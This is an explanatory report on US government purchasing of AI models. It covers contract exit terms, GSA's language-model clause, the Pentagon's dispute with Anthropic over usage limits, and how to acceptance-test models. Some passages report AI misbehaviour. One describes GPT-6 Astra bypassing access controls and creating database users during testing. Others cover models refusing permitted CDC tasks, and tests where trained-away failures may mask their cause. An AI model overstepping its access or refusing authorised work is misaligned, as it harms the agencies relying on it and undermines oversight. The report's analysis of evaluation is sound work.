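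According to GAO, an agency that starts from its own requirement can set terms for the AI but may wait a long time. When a vendor adds AI to something the agency already buys, the capability arrives sooner, but the contract may have no AI terms, and the agency risks unexpected costs and declining performance. Agencies can also buy AI as a product or as a service. Most of the contracts in the sample were for services, which GAO considers often preferable because somebody must keep checking that the results are accurate. GAO thought it was too soon to tell which approaches work best in which circumstances.

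Officials at all five departments and agencies reported trouble in the same six areas: access to experts, rights in data and intellectual property, traditional timetables and contract types, requirements and contract terms, testing, and price. The lack of experts makes several of the other problems worse. VA officials buying a system to help assess benefits claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a bidder because they lacked technical expertise. FEMA did not obtain certain data rights when it awarded the contract, and then couldn't share its model's assessments of disaster damage with state partners.

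The military's Maven programme, which searches imagery for possible targets, began without well-defined requirements so that it could acquire new capabilities quickly. Officials later found that they couldn't hold vendors to the weekly deliverables the programme needed, and they are now adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. Maven also awarded small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before making larger commitments, which lets a buyer compare real products even when it can't describe what it wants well in advance.

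The Army rejected an offer of AI for its XM-30 combat vehicle that included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. The fees would have totalled more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. Officials at Project Linchpin, which is building the Army's AI infrastructure, said buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the computers needed to run it.

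GAO recommended that the Defense Department, DHS, GSA and VA each require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically and submit them to a shared repository that GSA manages. All four agreed. A VA purchase shows why this is needed. In January 2023, VA dropped a tool for finding signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. Nobody documented the lessons, although VA had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. A repository would help the next buyer avoid the same mistake, but agencies would still lack the experts they need.

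### Contract terms for leaving a supplier

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the OMB memorandum known as M-25-22, requires AI contracts to include terms that limit lock-in by keeping the cost of switching suppliers down. These terms might require the supplier to pass on its knowledge, make data and models portable, give the agency rights in the code and models produced under the contract, and state its prices and licences clearly. Agencies should raise them in the solicitation, while the supplier still faces competition.

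A contract must permanently bar the supplier from using non-public agency inputs, or the resulting outputs, to train public or commercial models unless the agency explicitly consents. The supplier may collect and keep agency data only as far as the contract's purpose reasonably requires. Once an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the supplier on the format of the data, any date when access will expire, and a plan for transferring what the supplier owes it.

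Vought also suggests that agencies favour suppliers that avoid minimum spends, exclusive discounts and other incentives to concentrate spending on one firm. The $1 offers are hard to reconcile with this advice, although GSA reduced the risk of concentration by accepting them from competing suppliers at the same time.

M-25-22 does not cover the intelligence agencies, AI bought as a component of a national security system, or common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that suggests text. The Pentagon's classified networks are national security systems, so it can buy AI for them without these protections. For everything else, the requirements apply to solicitations issued from the end of September 2025 and to older contracts when an agency exercises an option to extend them.

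Portability also has a technical limit. An agency can export its documents, instructions and conversation records, and it may even own the changes a supplier made by fine-tuning a model for it. But it can't take the fine-tuned model to a competitor without the supplier's permission, because that model is a modified copy of the supplier's own. An agency that wants to be able to switch suppliers should put most of its effort into good records, its own test questions and standard connections, which it can use with another model.

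### GSA's clause for language models

M-25-22 lists the subjects a contract must cover but supplies no wording, and GSA has tried to write some. GSA published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6. It used the comment process for Schedule updates and at first allowed two weeks for replies, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). After suppliers objected, GSA published a revised draft on June 17 and took comments until August 3.

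GSA issued the clause on September 28, and it has been in effect since October 19. It is a class deviation, a standing departure from GSA's published regulation. Mondaq's headline, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), is slightly misleading because GSA has not completed a formal rulemaking. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the clause as policy until GSA either rescinds it or puts it through rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. GSA was scheduled to add the clause to Schedule contracts on November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.

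| Subject | March draft | June draft | Clause in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Those for AI capabilities | Those in which a language model will process government data | Those in which a language model is a material feature of the purchase and directly receives or produces government data |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited, components included | Prohibition removed, with screening based on risk | Contractors must maximise use of US systems and disclose changes made for foreign governments |
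| Other firms in the supply chain | Main contractor answers for them | Duties attached to four defined roles | Duties attached to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Contractor's own property | Keeps its base models | Also keeps its background data "in its original form" | Keeps background data even after modifying it, and general improvements to its models |
| Cost of removing a failed system | Contractor liable for reasonable costs in some cases | Liability capped | Liability capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

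All three versions give the government ownership of its data, prevent contractors from training models on it without authorisation, and override a supplier's conflicting commercial terms. The March draft went further and barred a model from refusing requests because of its supplier's policies, the issue behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. It also required suppliers to provide tools for exporting government data in a form that another system could use to rebuild it. The clause now in force still covers portability and requires suppliers to delete government data when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. An agency should therefore check that its export works before the contract ends.

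Suppliers complained most about being responsible for things they don't control. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports more than 75 comments on the June draft. Nvidia pointed out that some duties would fall on publishers of open models who never see government data and have no relationship with the government. These publishers couldn't comply, so agencies would lose access to their models. Palantir, which builds platforms that run other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for how those models behave. It asked GSA to withdraw the proposal and argued that the agency had no authority to make such a rule for the whole government.

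In *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, its comment on the proposal, the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) accepts that the government needs to protect its data. It recommends fixing a short list of terms on data, privacy and incident reporting and leaving the rest to individual orders. Otherwise, it argues, companies would have to build separate federal versions of their products, and the government would have fewer suppliers, slower updates and higher prices. In August, PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the revised draft's stronger protection for intellectual property but still wanted a narrower clause and a phased timetable.

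Agency buyers make the best case for a standard clause. Officials at every agency GAO selected said that vetted contract terms would help them, and VA officials called their own standard AI language outdated. A small agency is unlikely to get a large developer to change its terms of service, but GSA has more leverage because it can negotiate on behalf of much of the government. FEMA lost the ability to share its damage assessments because nobody secured the right to do so when the contract was awarded, and a standard term on ownership might have prevented that.

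GSA answered many of the objections. Duties now apply to suppliers that handle government data, as Nvidia had asked, and the clause doesn't cover a contractor's internal use of AI. Contractors also don't have to pass down the foreign-control requirements for models whose developers publish the weights, code and training data. Switzerland's Apertus may qualify for this exception, but Alibaba's Qwen does not because Alibaba publishes the weights without the training data.

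Palantir's complaint still has merit, because contractors can be responsible for meeting the requirements even when they don't control the underlying model, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out. For instance, a contractor has 72 hours after discovering a security incident that may affect government data to report it, but may depend on the developer to learn of it. A large integrator can obtain promises from the developer or absorb the risk, while a small one may decide not to bid. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some commenters were relieved by the final wording but still worried about how it will work in practice. The predictions of higher prices and fewer suppliers are untested, because the clause has been in effect only since October.

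### British and European contract rules

The UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, has no special rules for AI. It lets a public body design its own competition, so a buyer can require demonstrations or a trial before awarding the contract. It also requires buyers to publish more than they would under an American other transaction agreement. For most contracts above £5 million, the buyer must publish the contract and at least three performance indicators, and report on performance at least once a year.

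The Act restricts substantial changes to a contract after award, which is awkward for a product that changes every few months. A British buyer can avoid much of this difficulty by clearly describing the expected changes in the original contract, including how the supplier may replace the model and reprice the service. The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are statements of intent, and departments still need a contract to buy anything.

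The European Union's model clauses are closer in form to GSA's because they are written for buyers to attach to a contract. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025. It has a full set of clauses for AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk and a lighter set for others. The full set requires the supplier to manage risks, document the system and its data, keep logs, allow human oversight and accept audits.

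The EU clauses are voluntary and leave price, payment, intellectual property and liability to the rest of the contract. GSA's clause is compulsory for the purchases it covers and deals with ownership in much more detail. A European buyer may therefore learn more about how the supplier built the system but have to negotiate many of the exit terms itself. The Act gives a British buyer neither set of terms, so the buyer must write or borrow them.

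### The price of a free first year

Suppose an agency wants a chat service for 10,000 staff for three years. Supplier A charges $1 for the first year and $35 per person per month afterwards. Supplier B charges $20 per person per month throughout. B costs $2.4 million a year, or $7.2 million in total. A costs $1 in the first year and $4.2 million in each of the next two, or about $8.4 million in total.

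The agency may plan to enjoy the free year and then move to B, which would seem to bring the total down to $4.8 million. But moving costs money too. On assumed figures:

- Reconnecting the agency's records and rewriting its standing instructions costs $1.5 million.
- Testing and security approval cost $600,000.
- Two hours of retraining for each member of staff, at $60 an hour, cost $1.2 million.
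- Keeping A for three months while B comes into service costs $1.05 million.

These come to $4.35 million, so the plan costs $9.15 million, more than staying with A and almost $2 million more than choosing B at the start.

Good exit terms make switching much cheaper. Suppose A's contract guarantees standard connections and a complete data export, and the agency owns its tests. Reconnection might then cost $400,000, testing and approval $300,000, and one month's overlap $350,000. Retraining still costs $1.2 million, but the total falls to $2.25 million.

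| Plan | Subscriptions over three years | Switching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B from the start | $7.2 million | None | $7.2 million |
| A throughout | $8.4 million | None | $8.4 million |
| A, then B, without exit terms | $4.8 million | $4.35 million | $9.15 million |
| A, then B, with exit terms | $4.8 million | $2.25 million | $7.05 million |

In general, the free year costs more than B only if two years at A's later price cost more than three years of B and switching costs more than one year of B. A free year may still be worth taking if the agency learns from it which product its staff prefer, or if competition is likely to push prices down.

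Exit terms are valuable even to an agency that never leaves. Without them, this agency would do better to stay with A at any price up to about $39 per person per month, and A's sales staff can calculate that limit as easily as the agency can. Exit terms lower it to about $29.

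## Agreeing what the system may be used for

Besides price and exit terms, a contract for a frontier model has to specify which tasks officials may give it. Most agencies give this little thought, because no supplier objects to routine tasks such as summarising benefit appeals. The Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on which tasks to allow, and in March 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic's models from its systems and from work its contractors do for it.

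### Three kinds of limit

Suppose an analyst asks a model to merge phone locations, card payments and social media posts into a profile of everyone who attended a protest. A supplier that wants to prevent this can prohibit it in the contract, train the model to decline, or run a filter that blocks the request.

A contract term does not stop the model from carrying out a prohibited request. If the agency asks for the profiles, the model builds them, the agency is in breach, and the supplier can object only if somebody tells it. Both sides must agree to change the term, unless the contract refers to a usage policy that the supplier may rewrite on its own. GSA's clause reduces that risk by overriding conflicting commercial terms.

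A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so changing them requires further training. The developer can do this, or the agency can if it holds the weights and has permission to fine-tune them. Training is imprecise, and a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will also refuse some that merely resemble them. In 2025, a commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the company had to work with its partners to give the agency suitable access.

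Filters are separate from the model's weights, so whoever runs the filters can change them without changing the model. A supplier may do this without the customer noticing. Suppliers can also have staff review flagged activity and suspend accounts. They lose most of this power when the government hosts the system.

| Limit | Effect on a forbidden request | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
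| Contract term | None at the time, but a breach | Both parties, or the supplier alone if it controls the usage policy | As fast as they can agree |
| Trained refusal | The model usually declines | The developer, or an agency that may fine-tune the weights | Usually with the next version |
| Supplier's filter or staff | The filter blocks it, or staff suspend the account | Whoever runs the service | Within hours |

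Commercial Claude has all three, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has fewer. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't intervene. The usage policy for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of enforcing those two prohibitions. The dispute was therefore about the contract's wording, although both sides often argued as if it were about technical control of the model.

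### How the dispute unfolded

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and both prohibitions applied to the Pentagon's use throughout. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed its agreement with the company in July 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for generative AI. Officials told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

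On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, continued to exchange draft language with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

A military operation then added to the mistrust. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which media reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The California court had weaker evidence of this. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a remark to a software vendor, but nobody recorded why, and Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection.

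Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

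The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

The formal determination came on March 3 and relied on Section 3252 of the military procurement code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which applies across the government. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing contract language.

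Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because challenges under the 2018 Act must go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation challenged there. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

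### What each court decided

On August 27, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

| Issue | California district court | D.C. Circuit majority |
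|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 is about adversaries who sabotage or subvert | The 2018 Act covers any person who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
| Facts | No articulable reason to expect sabotage | "Ample support" for the Pentagon's concern |
| Free speech | Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the penalties | Failed negotiations were the reason |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | Urgency excused the lack of one |
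| Effect | Blocks the Section 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Leaves the 2018 Act designation in force |

The two statutory rulings are compatible because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 defines the risk as one that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as a law against covert acts, and a company that openly insists on contract terms is not acting covertly. The 2018 Act instead covers "any person" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority gave "manipulate" its neutral dictionary sense of skilful control, and held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse tasks. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the judges had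 no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and did not disagree with the California court's conclusions.

Henderson dissented only on this definition. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, summarises her view that Congress was worried about nefarious people who subvert products by deception. She also pointed out that, under the majority's reading, a contractor counts as certain to manipulate as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable.

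A word that follows "sabotage" and "or otherwise" usually takes some of its meaning from the words around it, which supports Henderson's reading. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and a person can extract data without malice, so the majority's reading is also plausible. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's account of the threats behind the law contradicts the dictionary definition.

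The courts are harder to reconcile on the facts. In his memorandum of March 2, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once it is deployed, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before installing it. The government offered no contrary evidence and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. Lin concluded that only the government's distrust set Anthropic apart. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. majority considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had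 refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

The courts disagree about whether Anthropic's speech led to the designation. Lin relied on the government's own statements, including Hegseth's accusation of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling" and Michael's claim that the risk increased as the company became more hostile in the press. She also noted that the same restrictions had troubled nobody for two years. The D.C. majority agreed that Anthropic's speech was protected and that the designation harmed the company, but found "no causal connection" between the speech and the designation. The timing allows either inference, because the public quarrel and the contractual refusal peaked in the same week. Michael's friendly email suggests that he didn't regard the company as a saboteur, but the department may simply have wanted its contract term.

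Lin also found procedural faults. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, but Hegseth discussed none in his letters to congressional committees. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings with the company. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

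For now, contractors may not use Anthropic's products in Pentagon work but may use them elsewhere, and civilian agencies may buy them. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, though such requests usually fail. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favor since 2018.

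### The case for "all lawful uses"

The government's position rests on four claims:

1. Elected leaders and the officials who answer to them decide what the armed forces may do, within the law.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself.
3. A model that refuses a task, or a supplier that withdraws it, can make an operation fail, whatever the supplier's motives.
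4. The department can't inspect a model well enough to rule this out, so it has to be able to trust the supplier.

The government concludes from these claims that it may insist on all lawful uses and exclude any supplier that refuses. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* stresses the claims about accountability and operational risk. The think tank filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. case. The danger to operations persuaded Katsas. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly.

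One can accept that elected leaders command the armed forces and still reject the conclusion. Amodei said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. A company that turns down a job leaves the customer free to hire another, and he repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. A contract term also cannot stop a model in mid-operation. The department has the same trust problem with every closed model, including those it continued to buy.

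A narrower version of the operational worry is still valid. Claude can refuse a request during an operation because of its training, without anyone at Anthropic intervening, and tests cover only some of the requests that officers will make. The Pentagon also uses Claude through other firms' products, so ending its own contract with Anthropic would not have removed the model. These are good reasons to choose a different model and to make contractors do the same on sensitive systems, but they don't explain why Anthropic had to stop selling to civilian agencies or why a defence contractor couldn't use Claude for its own payroll.

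Michael gave one example that looks like a real veto. By his account, Anthropic proposed in December that the department phone the company for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. No commander would want to depend on such a call. But the proposal would have loosened an absolute prohibition, and the department could have asked for a written list of exceptions instead.

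### The case for a supplier's limits

Anthropic argued that "lawful" is too weak a limit because the law does not yet account for what the technology can do. American agencies can buy many kinds of personal data without a warrant. People used to have some protection because combining the data took so much work, but a model removes most of that work. An agency could therefore assemble detailed profiles of millions of citizens without clearly breaking any law. Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous weapons mainly because, having trained and tested Claude, it did not believe the model could do such work without serious mistakes.

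If the law is outdated, the best answer is for Congress to update it. A company's prohibitions protect the public only while the company keeps them, and Anthropic abandoned most of its prohibitions during the negotiations. A new owner could abandon the rest, and another supplier might impose limits that the Pentagon's critics would find outrageous. But Congress may take years to act, and a contract can take effect next month. An imperfect private limit therefore has some value when the alternative is no limit, provided the state remains free to buy elsewhere.

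The argument about reliability has a different weakness, which is that the buyer could judge reliability for itself. The Pentagon tests models and has its own directive on developing and using autonomous weapons. Anthropic could have disclosed the failures it had seen and left the decision to the Pentagon. But a developer sees far more of a model's failures than any customer does, and a customer under pressure can easily ignore a warning.

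A separate argument is about the punishment rather than the limits. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser. They argue that developers will not build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, and that the government will therefore lose access to advanced models. Companies can avoid the penalty by agreeing to the Pentagon's terms or by never selling to it, but either way the Pentagon does not get a supplier that tells it about risks.

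So far there is little sign of a shortage of suppliers. OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and other companies followed. Safeguards that a company decided not to propose are harder to observe. Lin's evidence was mostly fears, such as those of trade associations and of 38 people working on AI, though it also included a partner that had replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. The former officials point to one problem that is already visible. The government has kept seeking access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, while defending in court its decision to exclude the company.

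### What rival suppliers accepted

Because of Hegseth's January order, any company that has since signed an AI contract with the Pentagon has presumably accepted some form of lawful-use provision. The contracts differ in the wording around that provision, and little of that wording is public.

The extracts OpenAI published from its agreement with the Pentagon allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording in March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially bought personal data. OpenAI says the agreement fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon can't widen its permissions by rewriting a directive, but outsiders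 can't verify this from the extracts.

Anthropic wanted to prohibit lethal autonomous warfare outright, while OpenAI's published wording prohibits it only where existing rules already do. But OpenAI said it would keep control of its safety filters, provide its models only through the cloud and involve engineers with security clearances. If that is accurate, OpenAI has more practical power to block a request than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, although it claims less of a right to object. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, written on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business.

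The news site The Information reported in April that Google had agreed that its system may be used for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported text, the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and Google has no veto over lawful operational decisions. "Not intended for" is much harder for a supplier to enforce than a buyer's promise not to use the system in those ways. xAI reportedly accepted the lawful-use standard in February, and no exceptions have become public.

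### Choices for the drafter

A list of forbidden uses is the clearest option for both sides, if the drafter defines the uses. Without definitions, "mass surveillance" might include buying location data on a whole city and searching it for one suspect, and "autonomous weapon" might include a missile defence system that fires faster than a person can react, which few people want to prohibit. In a usable list, the drafter specifies how many people's records make surveillance "mass", what a human must approve before a weapon fires, and whether research and training exercises count. The contract should also prevent the supplier from adding to the list after signing.

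A lawful-use clause avoids these definitions, but in practice the agency's own lawyers then decide what is lawful, often in secret, and courts may never review their decisions. The drafter can make the clause stricter by naming the laws and policies that apply, fixing them as they stand at signature, and requiring a written legal opinion for specified sensitive uses. The clause must also cover the model's behaviour, because an agency with permission for every lawful use still can't do its work if the model refuses, as the CDC found. The supplier should therefore disclose the refusals it has trained into the model and the filters it runs, and commit to adjusting them for authorised work.

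A dispute procedure suits uses that neither side can foresee. It might name an official with security clearance on each side, give them ten days to settle a disagreement, and refer any unresolved disagreement to a senior official or an agreed outside expert. Service should continue in the meantime. The standard disputes clause in US procurement contracts requires a contractor to keep performing while a claim is pending, but an "other transaction" agreement includes this duty only if the parties write it in. Emergencies need a separate rule, which might let the agency proceed at once and require it to report the use to the supplier or an inspector afterwards. Such a rule would have met the Pentagon's objection to telephoning for permission, though a supplier with an absolute objection to a use would not sign it.

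If a supplier refuses outright to allow a particular use, the agency can buy a model for that task from another supplier and keep the original model for everything else. The agency's gateway can send each kind of request to the model approved for it. Officials can then decide how the government uses AI without overriding the company's decision about what it will sell. This costs more than a single contract because the second model needs its own testing and security approval. The agency also has to keep the two kinds of work separate, because an analyst who summarises intelligence with one model and selects targets with another may be using both for the purpose the first supplier forbids.

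## Testing a model before accepting it

After an agency and a supplier agree on the permitted uses, the agency runs an acceptance test to find out whether the model does the work well enough. The delivered system must pass this test before officials rely on it. The agency defines the task and the failure rate it can tolerate, then builds test cases the supplier has not seen. It tests the whole system with its tools and users, attacks it, and records exactly which version it tested before deciding whether to accept it. This section uses the example of the benefits office that wants summaries of forty-page appeals.

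### Defining a failure

A requirement for "accurate summaries" is too vague to test. The office could instead count a summary as a failure if it leaves out a ground of appeal or states a fact that isn't in the file. Two caseworkers should mark the same sample separately. If they often disagree, the office needs a better definition of failure before it tests any model.

The tolerable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does, how likely somebody is to catch it, and how well people do the same job. If caseworkers overlook a ground of appeal in 1 case in 50, a model that overlooks one in 1 case in 100 is an improvement. A system that refused claims without anyone checking would need a much lower failure rate.

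The contract has to state the standard a system must meet, because an agency can't easily reject a system for failing a standard it never set. In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) propose turning each principle into a requirement, and then into a contract clause. Transparency, for instance, becomes a requirement to explain recommendations in terms users understand, and the supplier must demonstrate this in realistic scenarios before the agency accepts the system. They have not yet tried the method on a real purchase.

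### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of requests and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

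| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day still possible at a million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| More than 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 1 |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. The agency should fix the number of trials in advance, because a tester who keeps going until the result looks good will often get a good result by luck.

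Marking the trials costs far more than running them. At about 27,000 tokens an appeal and the token prices in the earlier hosting example, 30,000 summaries cost roughly $4,000. If a caseworker takes half an hour to check each one, at $60 an hour, marking them costs $900,000. Most agencies would therefore have a second model mark the summaries and have staff check a sample. But if the second model misses half of the failures, finding no failures in *n* trials only supports an upper bound of 6/*n* on the failure rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a statistical method for assessing how reliable automated markers are.

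Small tests can easily miss a failure rate that matters. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. In one flagged case, the model bypassed an application's access controls and created users directly in its database. The flag rate is about 1 in 1,600 tasks, or roughly 630 flags a day at a million tasks a day. An agency that ran 1,000 independent trials of a model with that failure rate would see no failures more than half the time.

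### Trials that are too alike, and work that is different

The 3/*n* rule overstates the evidence when trials resemble each other. Suppose the office gets its 30,000 trials by summarising 3,000 appeals ten times each. If the model always gets a given appeal right or always gets it wrong, the repeats add no evidence, and a test with no errors rules out only error rates above 1 in 1,000. In less extreme cases, the effective number of trials is roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *m* is the number of runs per appeal and *r* is the correlation between them. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, 30,000 trials provide about as much evidence as 5,500 independent ones. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that evaluators state which statistical model they use to analyse their results, which would expose this kind of mistake.

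Failures can also cluster after launch. A bad edit to the standing instructions affects every request that follows, so an average of 100 failures a day might mean none for a month and then 3,000 in one morning.

The bound also applies only to the mix of requests in the test. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 test appeals are handwritten and the model handles them all correctly. For handwritten appeals alone, the bound is 1 failure in 100. If a fifth of real requests are handwritten, a service that handles a million requests a day could fail on 2,000 handwritten ones a day, even though the model made no errors in the test.

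A forum essay, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, gives an example of results that depend on the setting. On one test built to tempt the model into misbehaving, the failure rate fell from 55.4 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. In more realistic work settings, Astra did only two to three times better than Sol. The essay concludes that OpenAI trained away particular failures and left their cause in place. The test's narrowness alone could also produce this pattern, but a buyer should be equally cautious in either case. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

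### Public benchmarks and private questions

Suppliers advertise their models' scores on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that anyone can download. Developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, because copies are widely available online. The score then partly measures memorization.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main tester of commercial models, uses public and private questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examines an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Z.ai rated the model's coding ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models fix reported faults in real software, and PortBench, a private test in which they rewrite programs in another programming language.

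| Model | Public test (percent) | Private test (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6 | 80.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 | 78.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 | 43.8 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public test and 36 on the private one. Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on the public test but clearly loses to it on the private one, so the two tests would lead a buyer to choose different models. The tests require different skills, so training on public questions may explain only part of the difference in results. An agency's work differs from both tests, which is a reason to test models on that work.

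The way a tester runs a benchmark also affects the score. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10 percent lower without a special prompt that Z.ai supplied. AISI has found that giving agents more computing power raises their measured ability, so a reported score may depend on more computing power than the agency will pay for.

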